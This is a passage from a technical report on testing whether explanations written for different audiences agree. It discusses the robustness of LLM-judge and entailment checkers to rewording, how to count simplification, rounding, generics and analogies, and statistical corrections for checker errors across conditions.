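| Program | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
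| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

MiniCheck and UniEval were fairly stable except under negation, which roughly halved their scores in all three domains. Paraphrasing, shortening and negation lowered AlignScore's results. Of the two SummaC programs, which apply an NLI model to pairs of sentences, SummaC-ZS reacted mainly to negation and simplification, and SummaC-Conv mainly to paraphrasing and negation. BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary given the source, fell with every edit except the added sentence. Synonyms alone lowered its score from 0.16 to 0.07.

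Simplification matters most for comparing audiences. It raised five of the six scores in the legal domain, perhaps because short sentences are easier to match with a source. The effect was smaller for scientific summaries and mostly slightly negative for stories, so no fixed correction would work across domains. These effects are also averages, so increases for some summaries cancel decreases for others. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of the changes regardless of direction, AlignScore was the least stable program on legal texts.

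The results for negation are hard to interpret because some of the edits changed the facts. To check the edits, Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to compare each edited sentence with the original summary. The model labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the domain, but at most about 5% of those from any other type of edit. They expected a high rate for negation, arguing that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning.

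The printed example doesn't support this explanation. The original says that a type of neural network learns from observations of fluids, and the edited version says that it does not. So the programs correctly lowered their scores for at least some of the negated summaries. The NLI check can't show how many, because an NLI model may itself misread negation, so people would have to compare the edits with the originals.

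Each of these programs scored a whole summary rather than labelling single claims, and for the long documents, that score was an average over sentences. A drop from 0.52 to 0.38 shows that a program reacts to wording, but not how many claims would get a different label.

Layout can also affect verdicts. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the blank lines, spacing or indentation of texts without changing the words. On student essays and potentially harmful chatbot replies, LLM judges did worse on average after these changes than after paraphrasing. The result is preliminary because each benchmark had only about ten texts, but removing formatting from both explanations before checking them is easy.

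### Rewording the judge's instructions

Valjakka and colleagues showed that changing the rule in a judge's prompt can change hundreds of verdicts. The studies in this section kept the rule the same and changed only the wording.

For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) put 880 items to 25 judges. One instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", for example, and another whether it was "accurate". An LLM judge may change its answer even when nothing in the prompt changes, so the researchers ran each set of instructions twice. They then calculated

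$$\text{effect of rewording} = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement with itself}$$

The results for true-or-false statements show why the second term is needed:

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Agreement between wordings | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | −11.4 points |
| Mistral Medium | 98.0% | 88.8% | −9.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | −3.0 points |
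| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% | −2.0 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | −1.6 points |

Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed their verdicts equally often between the two wordings. Mistral's changes came mostly from the wording, but DeepSeek changed almost as many verdicts when the same instructions were repeated. Wording may still affect DeepSeek more than this small difference suggests, because random variation can hide the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results from judges that gave the same verdict on repeated runs less than 90% of the time.

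Averaged over the remaining judges, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points on true-or-false statements, 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies, and 18.1 on rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. When the researchers grouped the coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Much of the drop therefore came from having five possible answers. This is a reason to use a few clearly defined labels rather than a scale, though the study didn't test the three labels used for entailment.

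None of the four tasks involved entailment. In the true-or-false task, the judge had to rely on its own knowledge because it had no text to check the statement against. Nobody independent checked that the instructions in each pair meant the same thing, so small differences in meaning may account for some of the loss.

In October 2026, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two tasks that are closer to comparing explanations. In one, the judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully an answer followed from evidence. In the other, it rated how much information two texts shared. Five models judged each item with five wordings of the instructions. The table gives the agreement between wordings as a kappa:

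| Judge | Faithful to the evidence | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.39 |

In a separate test with identical instructions, the models reached about 0.89. The better results for faithfulness are encouraging because judging faithfulness resembles checking a claim. Asking how much information two texts share is more like scoring two whole explanations at once, and the lower agreement on that question is another reason to label individual claims.

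The figures probably overstate how much the ratings moved. This kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as one from 1 to 5, and most disagreements about coherence in *JudgeSense* were by a single point. Some of the wordings also weren't quite equivalent. One asked whether a reply was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. People who compared pairs of instructions rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

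Subasic and colleagues also tried combining the five verdicts. On three datasets with human ratings, they kept only the items on which more than half of the wordings gave the same score. The correlation with the human ratings was then between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a simple average. But this method leaves out the items on which no score had a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers kept those items and used their average score, the advantage remained on only one of the three datasets. Running several wordings is therefore more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for correcting them.

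### Changes of tone and changes of strength

A language model does the rewriting in an audience comparison, and it may change more than the style. Wu, Ho and colleagues (October 2026) studied this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers, then asked 11 models that can read images whether a table or figure supported each claim. Each claim came with two images, the original that supported it and an altered one that refuted it. Each model answered ten times per image, and the researchers recorded how often it chose "support".

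Some edits affected only the tone, such as correcting the grammar or adding a decorative word like "noteworthy". Others could change how much the claim asserts. Asked for a more cautious tone, the rewriting model turned "46.6% of participants" into "approximately 46.6%", which is true in more situations and so easier to support. The table gives the range of changes across the 11 models, in percentage points:

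| Edit to the claim | "Support" answers when the image supports the claim | "Support" answers when the image refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the language | −1.1 to +1.4 | −1.3 to +2.6 |
| Make it more convincing to reviewers | −6.5 to −0.4 | −2.4 to +1.0 |
| Add one cautious word | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.4 to +3.7 |
| Make the tone more cautious | +1.8 to +6.2 | +2.4 to +9.0 |

Polishing the language, improving the flow or adopting an academic style made little difference to the verdicts. Rewriting claims to sound more cautious made all 11 models more likely to choose "support", whether or not the image supported the claim. Rewriting claims to impress reviewers tended to make the models less likely to choose "support" for supported claims, probably because it made some of those claims bolder.

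Part of this increase is expected from a good checker, since a weaker claim needs less evidence. But the increase persisted when Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put cautious words before numbers or comparisons. Either other changes of meaning remained, or the cautious tone itself also affected the models' verdicts.

Accuracy mostly stayed about the same because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all ten runs, so a shift of a few percentage points rarely changed the majority answer. Claims on which the runs were divided could be more affected. The evidence was an image rather than another explanation, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for entailment between texts.

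In Text B, replacing "lowers inflation" with "brings inflation down" should leave every verdict unchanged, but removing "usually" may rightly change one. A tester who treated that removal as only a change in style would count a correct verdict as an error.

People also find it hard to tell a change in tone from a change in the strength of a claim. Four of the researchers checked 282 of the rewritten claims and judged that 82% had kept their meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones had not. A style-only control rewrites an explanation in another register to see whether the checker's verdicts change, so a person needs to check that the rewrite has kept the conditions, quantities and words such as "usually".

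## How should simplification, analogy and added background be counted?

An explanation for a pupil usually has rounder numbers, fewer exceptions and more background than one for an economist. These differences change the content, so a strict checker flags them, but many readers would say the two texts still agree. In each example below, the checker labels the simple text against the precise one.

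| Change | Precise text | Simple text | Strict label | Label a sensible reader might want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | "Inflation fell to 3.1%." | "Inflation fell to 3%." | contradiction | entailment |
| Generalization | "Higher rates reduced borrowing in the 20 countries studied." | "Higher rates reduce borrowing." | neutral | entailment, if other evidence supports it |
| Omitted exception | "Most birds can fly, but penguins cannot." | "Birds can fly." | contradiction | entailment |
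| Analogy | "Higher rates slow spending." | "Higher rates work like the brake on a car." | neutral | entailment of the point it makes |
| Added definition | "The central bank raised its policy rate." | "The policy rate is the interest rate that the central bank sets." | neutral | harmless addition, if correct |

### Rounding

Adding "about" removes the contradiction in the first example, because 3.1% entails "about 3%". But "about 3%" doesn't entail 3.1%, since it could also mean 2.8%. The economist's exact figure is therefore neutral when the checker compares it with the pupil's text.

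A workable rule is to accept a number if the exact figure rounds to it, and to record the lost precision as an omission. The rule needs an exception for cases where rounding hides whether a figure has crossed a threshold. If a central bank aims for 2% inflation and the rate is 2.4%, the rule allows "inflation is 2%", but a pupil told this would think the bank had hit its target.

Checkers don't always accept correct rounding. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models real claims containing numbers, with evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. They then rounded the numbers and added "about", or replaced them with a range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent.

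| Model | True claims accepted, exact number | Rounded, with "about" | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 60.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Part of the drop may come from the choice of claims, because only 170 of the 260 true claims had a rounded version. But rounding barely affected GPT-5's results, while the two other models rejected many more true claims when the numbers were rounded. All three models rejected between 89% and 95% of claims with a wrongly rounded number, such as "about 1200 dollars" for 1,025. A tester can first run a few correctly rounded pairs through a checker to see whether it will penalise the pupil's text for rounding.

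### Generalizations and exceptions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can apply the result to a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), change past tense to present, or turn the result into advice. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion this broad, compared with 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote of them in March 2025. The number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models broadened findings much less often.

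These figures don't show how many summaries were wrong, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. They point out that such claims can make complex information more accessible. But a claim like "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and readers have to guess which.

When comparing audiences, it makes sense to label a broadened claim neutral and then check it against a wider reference. Advice should always count as a new claim, whatever the reader's age. For example, "Higher rates reduced borrowing" doesn't entail "The central bank should raise rates".

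Statements such as "Birds can fly" are called generics. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tolerance of exceptions as a hallmark of generics, so most people accept the sentence even though they know penguins can't fly. The strict label in the table comes from reading "birds" as "all birds". In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) generated about 19,000 examples of when generics hold or fail, and found that such exceptions are a challenge for natural-language inference.

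This weakens the objection to Text A for leaving out "usually". An adult might read "when the central bank raises interest rates… prices stop rising" as a generic that allows exceptions, though a pupil who knows nothing about the subject might not. Leaving out an exception matters when it could apply to the reader or to what the reader will do next. An explanation of how wings work can say that birds fly without mentioning penguins. But if a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, an explanation that says "It is safe" needs to include that exception, even if the text is for a child.

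### Analogies

An analogy contains little that is literally true or false about its subject. A splitter may return "Cars have brakes" as a claim, and the economist's text will neither entail nor contradict it. The library-card comparison in *ConsistencyAI* could lower coverage in this way.

The splitter should instead extract the point of the analogy, here that higher rates slow spending, and leave out the cars. The tester also has to consider what else the reader might infer. A brake works immediately, so the analogy supports Text A's false claim that prices stop rising almost at once. Comparing the economy to a heavy ship that slows down gradually would make the same main point and suggest the right timing. If an analogy strongly suggests something that contradicts the other text, a person should review it, because a checker given only the extracted point will miss the conflict.

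### Added definitions and background

If the economist's text doesn't define the policy rate, it is neutral towards any definition in the pupil's text, whether correct or false. Comparing the explanations can't show whether the definition is correct, so the tester needs another source to check it against.

*PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) presents a method for this problem in medicine. The researchers took 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' authors, and hired people with biomedical training to compare each sentence with the scientific abstract. Of the 2,740 sentences, 1,527 simplified something in the abstract and 1,213 (44%) added explanation. The annotators could not link 66% of the added explanations to any sentence in the abstract.

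PlainQAFact then scores a summary in four steps:

1. A small trained classifier labels each sentence as a simplification or an added explanation.
2. For a simplification, the program uses only the abstract as its source. For an added explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of clinical articles.
3. A language model picks out key phrases from the sentence, and a second model writes questions that those phrases answer. A third model answers the questions from the source, and the program measures how similar its answers are to the original phrases.
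4. The program averages the scores for the two kinds of sentence, weighted by how many there are of each:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar{s}\,n_s+\bar{e}\,n_e}{n_s+n_e}$$

Here *s̄* and *ē* are the average scores for simplifications and added explanations, and *n*ₛ and *n*ₑ are the numbers of sentences.

To test the method, You and Guo had GPT-4o write a false version of every sentence, for instance by changing a number or adding a negation. They then measured how often the method scored a correct summary higher than a false one, where 50% is chance. They ran the test on whole summaries and on the added explanations alone.

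| Method | Whole summaries | Added explanations only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 99.2% | 88.7% |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 as a judge | 85.3% | 67.0% |

All four did worse on added explanations. AlignScore scored 92.5% on whole summaries but fell behind PlainQAFact on the explanations. Adding medical sources clearly helped PlainQAFact, raising its score on the sentences that the classifier labelled as explanations from 72.7% with the abstract alone to 81.0%.

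In a separate test on summaries by language models, You and Guo removed sentences that added correct information. Scores from QAFactEval, AlignScore and SummaC rose by 6.0%, 4.9% and 1.9% respectively, which shows that helpful and accurate background had been lowering them.

GPT-4o probably did best because it could use its own medical knowledge. Using that knowledge helps in checking whether a definition is correct but is a fault in checking whether one text entails another, so a tester should ask the two questions in separate prompts. GPT-4o's results also varied much more between runs than PlainQAFact's.

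PlainQAFact has several weaknesses that matter for explanations written by models. Its classifier was right only 77% of the time, and annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as added (a kappa of 0.43). Its search can also return the wrong material. To check a sentence describing a contraceptive patch as an adhesive square, the program retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts and answered "petrolatum-infused gauze strip". On another dataset, made up of summaries written by language models, PlainQAFact scored 66.1%, while the older QuestEval scored 86.4%. You and Guo partly blame unreliable labels in that dataset, but they also found that PlainQAFact often misses wrong numbers.

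The basic idea still applies when comparing audiences. The first check finds claims in the pupil's text that the economist's text neither entails nor contradicts. The second compares those claims with a textbook or another trusted source, so the tester can report correct and false additions separately.

### When an added explanation removes a contradiction

Added background can also change the label of an existing claim. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem to conflict until we learn that Cassie buys it for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested whether models could write such explanations in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*.

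They started with 275 sentence pairs for which contradiction was the most common label among 100 people. No pair was labelled unanimously, and on average 62% of people chose contradiction. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, found a contradiction in 195 of the pairs. Thirteen models then each wrote a one-sentence explanation for every pair to reconcile its two sentences. An explanation succeeded if the judge now labelled the second sentence as entailed and found no conflict between the explanation and the first sentence.

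The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded with 62.6% of the pairs. In the first sentence of one pair, a group cooked all their food in a single clay pot, and in the second, they used multiple clay pots. The model explained that the pot had worn out and been replaced several times. The model turned 79.5% of the contradictions into entailments if we ignore whether its explanations fit the first sentence, so some explanations changed the verdict even though they conflicted with the text they were supposed to explain.

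When Chan and colleagues tested the judge with explanations that sounded relevant but resolved nothing, it accepted only 2% of those written by a model and 6% of those written by hand. But it was more lenient than people about genuine attempts. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations and agreed on 79. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge accepted 21 of those 79, including 9 that both researchers had rejected.

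Chan and colleagues found that the odds of removing a contradiction fell by about 13% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who saw the sentences as contradictory. They used short sentences and deliberately chose disputed contradictions, so clear conflicts between longer explanations may be harder to remove.

When a simple account and a precise one seem to conflict, it matters which reader gets the sentence that reconciles them. Suppose the economist's text adds, "Share prices react almost at once, but prices in shops take one to two years." A judge could then take Text A's "prices stop rising almost at once" to be about share prices and withdraw the finding of a contradiction. But the pupil never saw the added sentence and is probably still thinking of prices in shops.

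A judge should therefore accept a reconciliation only if the text with the simple claim contains it, or if that text's reader would obviously assume it. The tester can ask the judge to quote the words that resolve the conflict, then check which text they come from. If the pupil's own text says "Share prices stop rising almost at once", the two texts don't conflict.

### Identical claims or a shared core

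Strict equivalence, one of the two main positions on how much the content may change, requires each explanation to entail every claim in the other. This rule is easy to state and doesn't require deciding which facts matter. But almost any shorter text fails it, so the test mostly measures how much the model has simplified.

The alternative is to fix a core of claims that every reader must get and let other details vary, provided they are true and do not conflict with the core. This suits the purpose of an explanation better, but two testers may choose different cores and reach different results.

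Wen and colleagues take something close to the second position. In their October 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote four versions of each fact-checking explanation: direct, organised around the evidence, organised around the reasoning, and in plain language. A simulated reader with a given age, education, interests and way of thinking chose the version it preferred. The researchers used these choices to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, then trained it further on comparisons of its own rewrites.

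Another model, the fidelity auditor, checked every version against the full evidence. Its prompt allows "different sufficient subsets of evidence", so two readers can get different facts supporting the same verdict. But a version fails if it goes beyond the verdict's scope or drops important uncertainty, for instance by turning a dispute over an estimate into a flat denial or treating missing evidence as proof that something is false.

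For the test, the models rewrote the explanation of each of 271 claims for ten simulated readers. Three language models voted on whether each rewrite was faithful. They also played the reader and compared the rewrite with the original.

| Rewriting model | Faithful | Faithful and preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 69.9% |
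| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 95.8% | 86.2% |

The trained model narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra on the combined score but made unfaithful changes in about 4% of its rewrites, compared with 1% for GPT-6 Astra. The readers were all simulated, and they liked Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites even though about one in six failed the fidelity check, so reader satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a rewrite preserves the content.

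One of the claims was that plants on land and in the ocean can absorb all the carbon dioxide we emit. A simulated reader who liked careful analysis got several paragraphs, including a warning that the evidence did not measure how much nature could absorb. Another who relied on intuition got only the verdict and one sentence of explanation. Strict equivalence would count the missing warning as a difference, while a fixed-core standard would do so only if the warning were part of the core. The auditor compares each version only with the evidence, so it can't measure how much two readers' versions have in common.

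### Testing both positions on Text A

Suppose the core of Text B is that a higher policy rate usually lowers inflation, that this takes one to two years, and that it happens mainly because people buy less. Here are three possible texts for the pupil:

| Text for the pupil | Strict equivalence | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|
| Text A, as written | fails on timing, currency, loans and "usually" | fails on timing and "usually" |
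| "Higher interest rates usually lower inflation after one to two years, mainly because people buy less." | fails, because the currency is missing | passes |
| "Higher interest rates usually lower inflation after one to two years, helped by a stronger currency." | fails, because lower demand is missing | fails, because lower demand is missing |

Both positions reject Text A. They disagree about the second text, which most teachers would probably accept.

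Even the fixed core needs entailment checks in both directions. Suppose the core claim is that higher rates usually lower inflation, and the pupil's text drops "usually". The pupil's text still entails the core claim, because if higher rates always lower inflation, then they usually do. To catch the overstatement, the checker also has to test whether the core entails what the pupil's text claims about the same point.

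Every claim in the third text follows from Text B, so its coverage is 100%. Yet the pupil could conclude that higher rates work mostly through the currency and leave nobody worse off, when they work mainly by making people spend less. A strict equivalence test would detect the missing claim, but would give it the same weight as the missing claim about the currency in the second text.

### Which omissions mislead?

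*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) offers a way to decide which claims belong in the core. It calls a missing fact critical if revealing it would make the text's implied conclusion much less plausible. In its example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years and that this proves the government's policies are working. The figure is correct, but the politician doesn't mention that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, or that many people no longer counted as unemployed because they had stopped looking for work. Both of these facts are critical. The politician also omits that many of the jobs were in hotels and shops, but that fact isn't critical because it doesn't affect the conclusion.

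By this rule, the pupil's text can leave out the currency, because adding it would hardly change what the pupil concludes. The third text has to mention lower demand. For partisan readers, the core of an explanation of a rate rise would have to include both lower inflation and more expensive loans, since leaving out either could change a reader's view of the policy.

Tang and colleagues built a program that applies the rule. It separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out, works out the implied conclusion, and tests whether that conclusion would still hold if one of its assumptions were false. On 2,000 political claims, a checker called HiSS recognised 37.9% of the half-truths by itself and 66.8% with the program's help. Only 55.3% of the claims it labelled half-true with that help were half-true, so people would still need to review the results.

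Other studies suggest that misleading omissions are hard to detect. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that in news previews they rarely change the topic and instead distort the perspective or what the text implies. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models can often tell how readers are likely to interpret a message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads when that depends on missing information. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) lists simplifying complex issues among eight common types of omission in news, along with playing down risks and leaving out other viewpoints. A checker that looked only for the type of omission would therefore flag almost every text for a child, so it has to consider what the reader would conclude.

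## How do checking errors distort measured divergence, and can they be corrected?

A checker that makes one mistake in a hundred sounds reliable, but an audience comparison needs a lot of verdicts. Suppose a pupil's text has 8 claims, an economist's has 12, and the checker compares each claim in one text with each claim in the other. That makes 96 pairs. If the texts never contradict each other, but the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

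$$1-0.99^{96}\approx 62\%$$

The errors are probably not independent. A checker that misreads "almost at once" in one pair may misread it in others, so false alarms would cluster and more comparisons would have none. The average would still be just under one false alarm per comparison.

Checking each claim against the whole other text takes only 20 verdicts, so at the same 1% error rate the chance of at least one false alarm drops to 18%. The examples below use this method.

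### Working back from the observed rate

Most claims in two explanations of the same thing don't conflict, so false alarms can easily outnumber real contradictions. If 20 of 1,000 claims really contradict the other text, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 980. The measured contradiction rate would be 4.6% instead of the true 2%, and almost two-thirds of the flagged claims would be false alarms.

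The same reasoning works for any rate. If π is the true contradiction rate, the observed rate *p* combines the real contradictions that the checker finds with its false alarms:

$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)$$

Collecting the terms with π gives

$$p=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\pi+(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

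This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With an observed rate of 6% and the same checker,

$$\pi=\frac{0.06+0.97-1}{0.85+0.97-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.82}\approx3.7\%$$

The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-alarm rate among claims that don't conflict. The denominator is Youden's *J*, a common measure of test quality that is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses.

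The corrected rate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. It would be 1.3% if the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, and 4.8% if it were 0.98. Changing the sensitivity only moves the rate to 4.2% (at 0.75) or 3.3% (at 0.95).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the checker above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 17%. Contradiction rates are usually below such a point and coverage is often above it, so checkers tend to overstate contradiction and understate coverage. Both errors make the explanations look more different than they are. For example, a checker that recognises 90% of entailed claims and wrongly accepts 5% of the others would report a true coverage of 70% as 64.5%.

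The correction also works for all three labels at once. The tester estimates a table, rather than two numbers, of how often the checker gives each label to claims that are really entailed, contradicted or neutral, and then inverts it. Lee and colleagues simulated this with six categories of recommendation for 1,000 imaginary papers. The judge put 312 papers in a category that really held 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. But the standard error rose from about 2 papers to 12, because the program had to estimate many more error rates from 200 labelled examples.

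### When the errors depend on the register

All of this assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rate in every condition. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured, and show what happens if it doesn't:

| Comparison | True contradiction rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations for economists | 2% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 4.6% |
| One for a pupil, one for an economist | 2% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 8.6% |

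The true rates are identical, so the difference of about 4 percentage points comes entirely from the checker. A same-audience control can't reveal this because it compares texts in one register, as do the repeated prompts in *ConsistencyAI*. Subtracting the control from the cross-audience result would leave the 4 points in place, and they would look like an effect of the audience.

Correcting both rows with the specificity from the first would increase the false difference from 3.9 to 4.8 points. The economists' rate would correctly become 2%, but the cross-audience rate would become 6.8%.

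Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. For each condition, calculate the bias

$$b=(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)-(1-\text{sensitivity})\,\pi$$

The measured difference between two conditions is then wrong by the difference between their biases, which are 2.6 and 6.6 points in the table. Even when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, the biases can differ because the true rates differ. If the first checker compared conditions with true rates of 2% and 6%, it would report 4.6% and 7.9%, so a real difference of 4 points would shrink to 3.3.

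In October 2026, Crayton found an effect of this kind in a study of pressure on chatbots. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer decided whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, which most researchers would consider good, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 1 of 38 responses under one prompt to 7 of 21 under another. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

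A second test used the same 300 cases under each prompt. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. When a separate language model labelled every response, the difference was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Relative to those labels, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). No people labelled the responses, so this measures disagreement with a second model, although a third model's labels also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

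An LLM judge can agree closely with people and still produce false differences between conditions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with known biases and compared conditions that did not really differ, so a test should have reported a difference about 5% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, one judge that agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time. Arawjo also constructs an example in which a judge that rewards length compares ordinary feedback with a version in plain writing. Because the plain version is shorter, the comparison mixes the judge's bias with the effect of the style. The same could happen with an explanation written for a pupil.

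It is less clear how often a judge's accuracy differs between groups of texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a hate speech judge had an F1 score of 0.754 on texts about Asian people and 0.959 on texts about Christians. By contrast, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests for differences in how well models predicted the labels of people from different groups, none of which was significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither study varied the register, so the example's drop from 0.97 to 0.93 could be too large or too small, and a tester has to measure the actual difference.

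### Measuring the errors in each condition

The remedies differ in how well established they are:

| Remedy | What it measures | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-only control | false alarms caused by register | the rewrite keeps the content | inference from the error model |
| Planted contradictions | sensitivity | planted conflicts are as hard to find as real ones | common in tests of checkers; its use in this correction is an inference |
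| Human labels for each pair of audiences | both error rates | the labelled claims are a random sample, and the people are right | established for comparisons of prompts or models; its use for audiences is an inference |
| Resampling by topic | uncertainty | topics are independent of one another | established |

For a style-only control, a model rewrites Text B, the economist's explanation, in words for a pupil without changing what it claims:

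> "When the central bank raises its main interest rate, prices usually rise more slowly after one to two years. This is mostly because people buy less, and partly because the country's money is worth more abroad."

The checker then compares the rewrite with the original. If a person has confirmed that the content is the same, every contradiction the checker reports is a false alarm. In the illustrative example, it would flag 7% of the claims, so the missing value, specificity, is 0.93, and the correction returns the cross-audience rate to 2%. Subtracting the 7% from the observed 8.6% gives 1.6%, which is slightly too low because the checker also misses some real contradictions.

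Every claim in a perfect rewrite is entailed, so the control doesn't test neutral claims, which the other text neither entails nor contradicts. Real explanations for two audiences contain many of these. Some checkers mistake extra details for errors, as GPT-5.4 did with one of the prompts that Valjakka and colleagues tested, so their specificity may be lower on neutral claims. A tester can partly check for this by deleting a sentence from some of the rewrites. If the second sentence above is deleted, the original's claim about the currency becomes neutral, and a checker that calls it a contradiction is wrong.

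The control also shows how many false omissions result from the change in register alone. If the checker labels 12% of the claims in a perfect rewrite as neutral, its sensitivity to entailment across registers is at most 88%, and measured coverage between real audiences will be too low.

A tester can measure a checker's sensitivity by planting contradictions, such as a changed delay, and counting the share it detects. To measure sensitivity across registers, the tester has to plant them in the pupil's version, because a checker may detect a conflict between two technical sentences but miss the same conflict when one is in simple words.

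How should a tester divide the work between conflicting and non-conflicting claims? Lee and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for accurate judges:

$$\frac{\text{non-conflicting}}{\text{conflicting}}\approx\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}}$$

For an observed rate of 6% and the original checker, this ratio of non-conflicting to conflicting claims is about 7 to 1, so 300 labelled claims should include about 262 non-conflicting and 38 conflicting ones. If the checker also judges 2,000 unlabelled claims, the corrected rate is 3.7%, with a margin of about ±2.8 percentage points under their variance formula. Splitting the labels equally would widen the margin to ±3.5 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so planting more contradictions would barely reduce it.

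Human labels on the real comparisons are a check on both artificial tests. Arawjo recommends labelling at least 30 randomly chosen items per condition, using the same items in every condition and keeping them separate from any examples used to improve the judge's prompt. That may be enough for average quality scores, but at a contradiction rate of 2%, 30 claims contain fewer than one contradiction on average. Even an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 7% across registers and 3% within one requires about 460 non-conflicting claims per condition, by the usual formula.

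The labels should cover every pair of audiences in the test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes calibration as a property of the data a judge sees, not of the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method of adjusting a judge's confidence may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. A tester who has measured errors between pupils' and economists' texts would need new labels after adding texts for partisans. Because four audiences make six pairs to label, there is good reason to test only a few.

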